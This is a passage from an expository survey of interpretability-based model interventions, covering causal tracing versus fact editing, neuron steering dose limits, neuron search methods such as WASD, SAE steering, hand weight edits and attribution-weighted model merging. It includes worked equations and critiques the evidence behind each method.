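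Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would work. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. For one kind, success was related to the tracing results, but the layer edited was still a far better predictor.

The earlier invented model with one neuron and one head, $n = \text{relu}(wx)$ and $y = un$, suggests a reason. Fine-tuning raised $w$ from 1 to 3 and the output from 2 to 6. We can bring the output back to 2 by lowering $w$ to 1, or by lowering $u$, which fine-tuning did not change, from 2 to 2/3. An edit can override stored information anywhere between the place where the model stores it and the output.

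The two edits may still have different side effects. Suppose the head also passes on a second neuron with an activation of 3, which normally adds 6 to the output. Lowering $w$ leaves that contribution at 6, while lowering $u$ cuts it to 2. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) later found some support for this idea when they edited facts by training only selected components. Edits to the components that look facts up had fewer side effects and held up better across question formats than edits to components selected by other methods. Localisation can therefore help with editing, but only if it finds the right kind of component.

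### Three claims about the same parts

When researchers call parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, they may mean that removing the parts breaks the behaviour, that the parts can reproduce the behaviour on their own, or that changing the parts alters the behaviour as intended with few side effects. Only the third gives control over the behaviour, and parts can meet the first two criteria without meeting it.

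The heads that activation patching ranked highest for following instructions were necessary for that behaviour but could not produce it on their own. When two heads are interchangeable, either one is enough to produce the behaviour, so removing only one doesn't stop it. Removing a component circuit usually harms other tasks almost as much as its own, so nobody could use it to adjust one task alone.

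Copying parts of a tuned model into its base model tests whether those parts are sufficient for the tuned behaviour. When Sun and colleagues copied only the top 5% of heads and neurons, the base model recovered a substantial share of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions. Parts chosen by Weight Patching, which swaps weights, worked consistently better than parts chosen by activation patching.

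Sun and colleagues also checked whether the effect was specific. They restored 2,000 early neurons found for one instruction and tested the model on all six instructions. This usually helped most with the instruction the neurons were found for, but it partly restored others too. The experiment is closer to a test of control because it measures what else changes. However, all six instructions concern the form of the answer, such as its punctuation or layout, so the test could not detect damage to unrelated abilities.

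### How far a neuron can be pushed

A researcher can steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. The simplest way to steer with a neuron is to add more of the vector it writes. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied when this changes a behaviour and when it only ruins the text. Steering with one neuron in Qwen3-4B switches the output from English to Chinese, and steering with one in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model multiply when it should add. Adding too much of either neuron's vector produces repetitive nonsense.

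Let $r$ be the residual vector, $v$ the vector the neuron writes, and $t$ the dose, meaning the multiple of $v$ that the researcher adds. The next layer normalises the result, so its length hardly matters and what counts is how far the dose has turned it towards $v$. Because $r$ and $v$ are usually almost at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the new residual vector and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1 + g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

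This agreed with measurements to two decimal places in six model architectures. A behaviour changes when the cosine passes a trigger, which is about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic operation. The text collapses when the cosine passes a ceiling, so neuron steering works only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on the family of models. Text from Qwen and Llama models collapses when $g$ reaches 1.4 to 1.7, but text from Gemma models collapses at about 0.31. Suppose the residual vector has a length of 100, the neuron's vector has a length of 2, and the trigger for Chinese is 0.3:

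| Dose $t$ | Cosine | If text collapses at $g = 1.5$ | If text collapses at $g = 0.31$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | English | English |
| 20 | 0.37 | Chinese | Nonsense |
| 50 | 0.71 | Chinese | Nonsense |
| 80 | 0.85 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

No dose works in the last column, because the text collapses at 15.5, below the 15.7 needed to switch it to Chinese. The table also shows why studies that use one fixed dose can contradict each other. A neuron that gives good control at a dose of 20 or 50 looks merely destructive at 80.

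Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, since "coherent control" means that the behaviour changes before the text collapses. The rule is useful only if someone can predict the trigger and the ceiling. Liu predicted the ceiling for 15 new neurons from the weights and one ordinary run of the model, with an average error of 0.14. Nobody can yet predict the trigger from the weights, so Liu estimated it from the type of behaviour. Using both values, Liu correctly forecast whether the neuron could be steered in 11 of the 15 cases, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 10, so the theory explains failures better than it predicts them.

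Interventions can fail for other reasons too. A neuron very late in the network may have no effect because too few layers remain to act on its output. Some Gemma models normalise the output of each MLP layer, which limits how far one neuron can move the residual stream.

The most important result for attribution is that ranking neurons by a local gradient found none of four neurons known to control a behaviour. With the same amount of computation, Liu found all four by comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then testing the best candidates at a range of intervention strengths. The four neurons had gradients close to zero because they wrote in directions that barely affected the output at first but that later layers amplified. Four hand-picked neurons are too few to show how often gradient rankings fail, but the result is a good reason to test large interventions directly.

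### Neurons as sufficient conditions

Instead of pushing one neuron, a researcher can look for a set of neurons that guarantees an output when fixed at chosen values. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, search for the smallest such set. Their method works as follows:

1. Make variants of a prompt by deleting or replacing words, and record each neuron's activation and its contribution to the output.
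2. Rank the neurons by average contribution, using an existing attribution tool called Circuit Tracer.
3. Go down the list, fixing one more neuron each time, and keep it only if the model then gives the original output on more of the variants.
4. Stop when the output stays the same on 90% of variants, and drop any neuron that turns out to be unnecessary.

In Gemma-2-2B, fixing the neurons that WASD selected, 1.5 on average, kept the model's judgement of a film review the same on 92% of variants. When the task was completing a fact, fixing an average of 2.8 neurons kept the answer the same on 93%. Fixing the three to ten neurons with the highest attribution scores kept the output the same on only 31–50% of variants, and on the film reviews, fixing ten worked less well than fixing three. WASD's high scores are unsurprising, though, because its search continues until it reaches 90%.

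WASD also fixes each neuron at a value far from normal, 6.5 times the highest activation recorded for it. The results therefore show that a few neurons can force an answer, not that they produce it when the model runs normally. Yu, Liu and colleagues warn that too large a multiple turns the method into a search for the output that a single neuron promotes most strongly, and a set of one or two neurons looks close to that case. The "neurons" also appear to be units of the replacement model that Circuit Tracer uses, which would make them more like transcoder features than the original model's neurons.

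A second experiment gives better evidence of control because it used the neurons on new prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues found neurons that kept the output in Chinese on a few Chinese prompts, and then fixed them while the model completed English sentences:

| Method | Output in Chinese | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASD | 89.4% | 0.29 | 251 |
| Examples in the prompt | 60.4% | 0.24 | 1,162 |
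| Top five neurons by attribution | 14.8% | 0.22 | 332 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely another language model finds the text, so a lower number suggests more fluent writing. The figure for prompting varied so much between outputs that it means little. The measure of meaning is also indirect, since it compares an English prompt with its Chinese continuation. A good continuation need not mean the same as the prompt. A stronger test of side effects would check whether the model still gets facts right after the switch.

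The gap between 89.4% and 14.8% is large enough to matter despite these problems. Both methods used the same attribution scores, but WASD used them only to choose candidates and then tested each one.

### Choosing neurons by what they write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering with neurons worked about as well in open models as trained methods such as steering vectors. They chose the neurons using passages that activate them, automatic descriptions, and J-lens readings of what the neurons write, so a researcher can steer this way without labelled examples or further training. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better than the same neurons at detecting harmful text.

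A unit's effect on the output seems to matter more for steering than what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored each sparse-autoencoder feature in two Gemma 2 models separately on how well it detected a pattern in the input and how strongly it drove the output. Features with a high input score and a low output score hardly changed the text, while those with a low input score and a high output score steered better and produced more fluent writing. Earlier layers contained more input-detecting features, and later layers contained more features that drove the output.

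This may help explain why sparse autoencoders have a poor reputation for steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a large benchmark and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. If a researcher picks a feature because it is active on Chinese text, the feature may detect Chinese well but do little to make the model write it. An attribution score on a single prompt can cause the same mistake, because it measures how much a unit contributed at its normal activation, not its effect at ten times that level.

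Some behaviours also need more than one neuron. One neuron may be enough to make a model switch language, because that choice affects every later word. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, so successful steering with single neurons may be little evidence that facts can be edited the same way.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

Changing a model's weights gives a different kind of control because it alters the model itself. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small language model by hand, using a subcomponent found by adversarial parameter decomposition. The subcomponent is part of the third MLP layer's output matrix and is important where the model predicts an emoticon, such as the end of ":)". They wanted the model to predict "o" there instead.

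Bushnaq and colleagues left the subcomponent's read vector, $v$, alone and changed what it writes. If $u_o$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the letter "o", the edited weight matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha\,u_o v^\top$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $x$, this changes the layer's output by $-\alpha\,(v \cdot x)\,u_o$. The minus sign is there because $v \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons. With $\alpha = 3$, a reading of −2 adds $6u_o$ and makes "o" more likely, while a reading of 0 adds nothing. The edit therefore affects other text only as far as the subcomponent reads something in it.

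The edited model did predict "o" more often on emoticons. To judge the side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. They measured how much each method changed the model's predictions for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and for all other tokens across the dataset:

| LoRA compared with the hand edit | Nearby tokens | All other tokens |
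|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| Trained on 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

"Better" here means fewer side effects for a similar rise in the probability of "o". With 10 examples, LoRA learned to limit side effects on text like its training examples, but it caused more than the hand edit did on other text. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both measures. A developer with plenty of examples would do better to train the model than to edit it by hand.

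The hand edit needed no examples of its own, but it required decomposing the whole model, which makes sense only if one decomposition serves many edits. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to this one task. Some of the side effects may occur because the one layer between the edit and the output also reads what the edit adds. They suggest choosing a direction that this layer does not read, or combining the two methods by training a LoRA that can use only the vectors of chosen subcomponents.

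The edit changes the 768 numbers of one write vector, which slightly changes nearly all of the roughly 2.4 million entries in the original matrix. Someone who compared the original and edited models weight by weight would find nothing to suggest that the edit concerned emoticons.

### Merging models with weight scores

Developers sometimes combine several fine-tuned versions of one base model by averaging their weight changes. This can dilute a useful change in one model with irrelevant changes in another. Sun and colleagues used their Weight Patching scores to decide how much each model should contribute to each head and neuron. If $s_k(c)$ is the score of component $c$ in model $k$, the model's share is

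$$\alpha_k(c) = \frac{\max(s_k(c), 0)}{\sum_j \max(s_j(c), 0)}$$

The merged component is the base component plus each model's weight change multiplied by that model's share. For example, if a neuron scores 0.3 in a coding model and 0.1 in an instruction-following model, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If one of the neuron's weights rose by 0.4 in the first model and fell by 0.2 in the second, the merged weight rises by 0.25, whereas a plain average would raise it by 0.1. When no model has a positive score for a component, all the models get equal shares.

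Sun and colleagues merged versions of Llama 2 13B that specialised in code, mathematics and following instructions. They compared their method with six others on six benchmarks, two for code, two for mathematics, one for general knowledge and one for following instructions. The first two columns of scores are averages over all six benchmarks, and the last two leave out the one for instructions:

| Models merged | Weight Patching | Best other method | Weight Patching, no instruction test | Best other method, no instruction test |
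|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

Weight Patching has the best overall average for three of the four combinations, but without the instruction benchmark it scores below the best rival every time. Its advantage comes entirely from following instructions, the behaviour that Sun and colleagues had studied. We would hope for this result if the scores identify the weights behind that behaviour. However, the same benchmark also supplied the instructions for their analysis, so a test on different instructions would be more convincing.

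The gain is also oddly large. The merged code and instruction model scored 54.0 on the instruction benchmark, compared with 35.5 for the instruction model alone. Preserving the instruction model's weights cannot explain a score higher than its own. Plain averaging also beat the instruction model, scoring 40.3, so some of the improvement probably comes from merging itself. Repeating the merge with the attribution scores shuffled among components would show how much of the rest depends on the attribution.

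### Changing a behaviour without explaining it

Changing a small group of weights can be enough to change a behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues removed a trained behaviour by restoring about 1% of a tuned model's weights to their base values, while largely preserving its measured capabilities. A behaviour usually depends on a chain of steps, and interrupting one step can stop it, so this result does not show that the restored weights contain the behaviour.

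In the earlier example of ten neurons that together push a head past a threshold, removing any three of the neurons stops the behaviour. There are 120 such sets of three, and two of them may share no neurons. A search for a few parts that change the behaviour could return any of these sets. Each set leaves out the other seven neurons, the head, and the later neurons that turn the head's output into words.

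Even a full list of the parts would not be a full explanation, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out about their own graphs of subcomponents. The graphs record how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them. Suppose a part receives an input of 2 and produces an output of 4. It could be doubling the input or squaring it, and removing the input would lower the output by 4 either way. But an input of 3 would produce 6 if the part doubles and 9 if it squares. Switching the part off doesn't require knowing which function it computes, but predicting its behaviour on new inputs does.

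A change in behaviour can also leave the ability in place. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These models would pass a benchmark of their answers, so the failure is easy to miss without looking inside the model.

### Lasting edits and temporary steering

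A weight edit stays in the model, so it affects every prompt and token position and is included in every copy made afterwards. Steering lasts only while the operator keeps adding the vector. The operator can apply it to one conversation, change its strength partway through, or stop and get the original behaviour back. Seth and colleagues' toolkit, *CircuitKIT*, has a similar split between temporary and lasting changes. It finds circuits by intercepting activations during a run, but it applies circuit-based changes by rewriting weights and can save the result as a new checkpoint.

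The two kinds of intervention can still have the same effect while they are active. A 2026 blog post described how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by rewriting some of its weights without training it. Astra had found that the smaller model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short examples with and without repetition, used them to identify a direction in the activations that isolated the repetition, and changed the MLP output matrices at selected places. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations.

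The algebra is short. If we add a rank-one matrix $d s^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$, then for an activation vector $h$

$$(W + d s^\top)\,h = Wh + (s \cdot h)\,d$$

The edited layer does what it did before and also adds $d$, scaled by $s \cdot h$, to the residual stream. In an invented example, $s \cdot h$ might be 0.1 on ordinary text and 4 when the model starts to repeat itself, so the edit would do almost nothing until the repetition began. Ordinary steering adds the same multiple of $d$ whatever the text. ZhiW found that training $s$ to control when $d$ is added made Astra's edit more effective. The emoticon edit has the same form, with $u_o$ as the direction and the subcomponent's read vector determining the strength.

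Because of this equivalence, a researcher can first try a change as steering, adjust its direction and strength on a wide range of prompts, and write it into the weights only once the side effects look acceptable. Testing first matters because $s \cdot h$ is rarely exactly zero, so a permanent edit slightly changes the model's output even on untested prompts.
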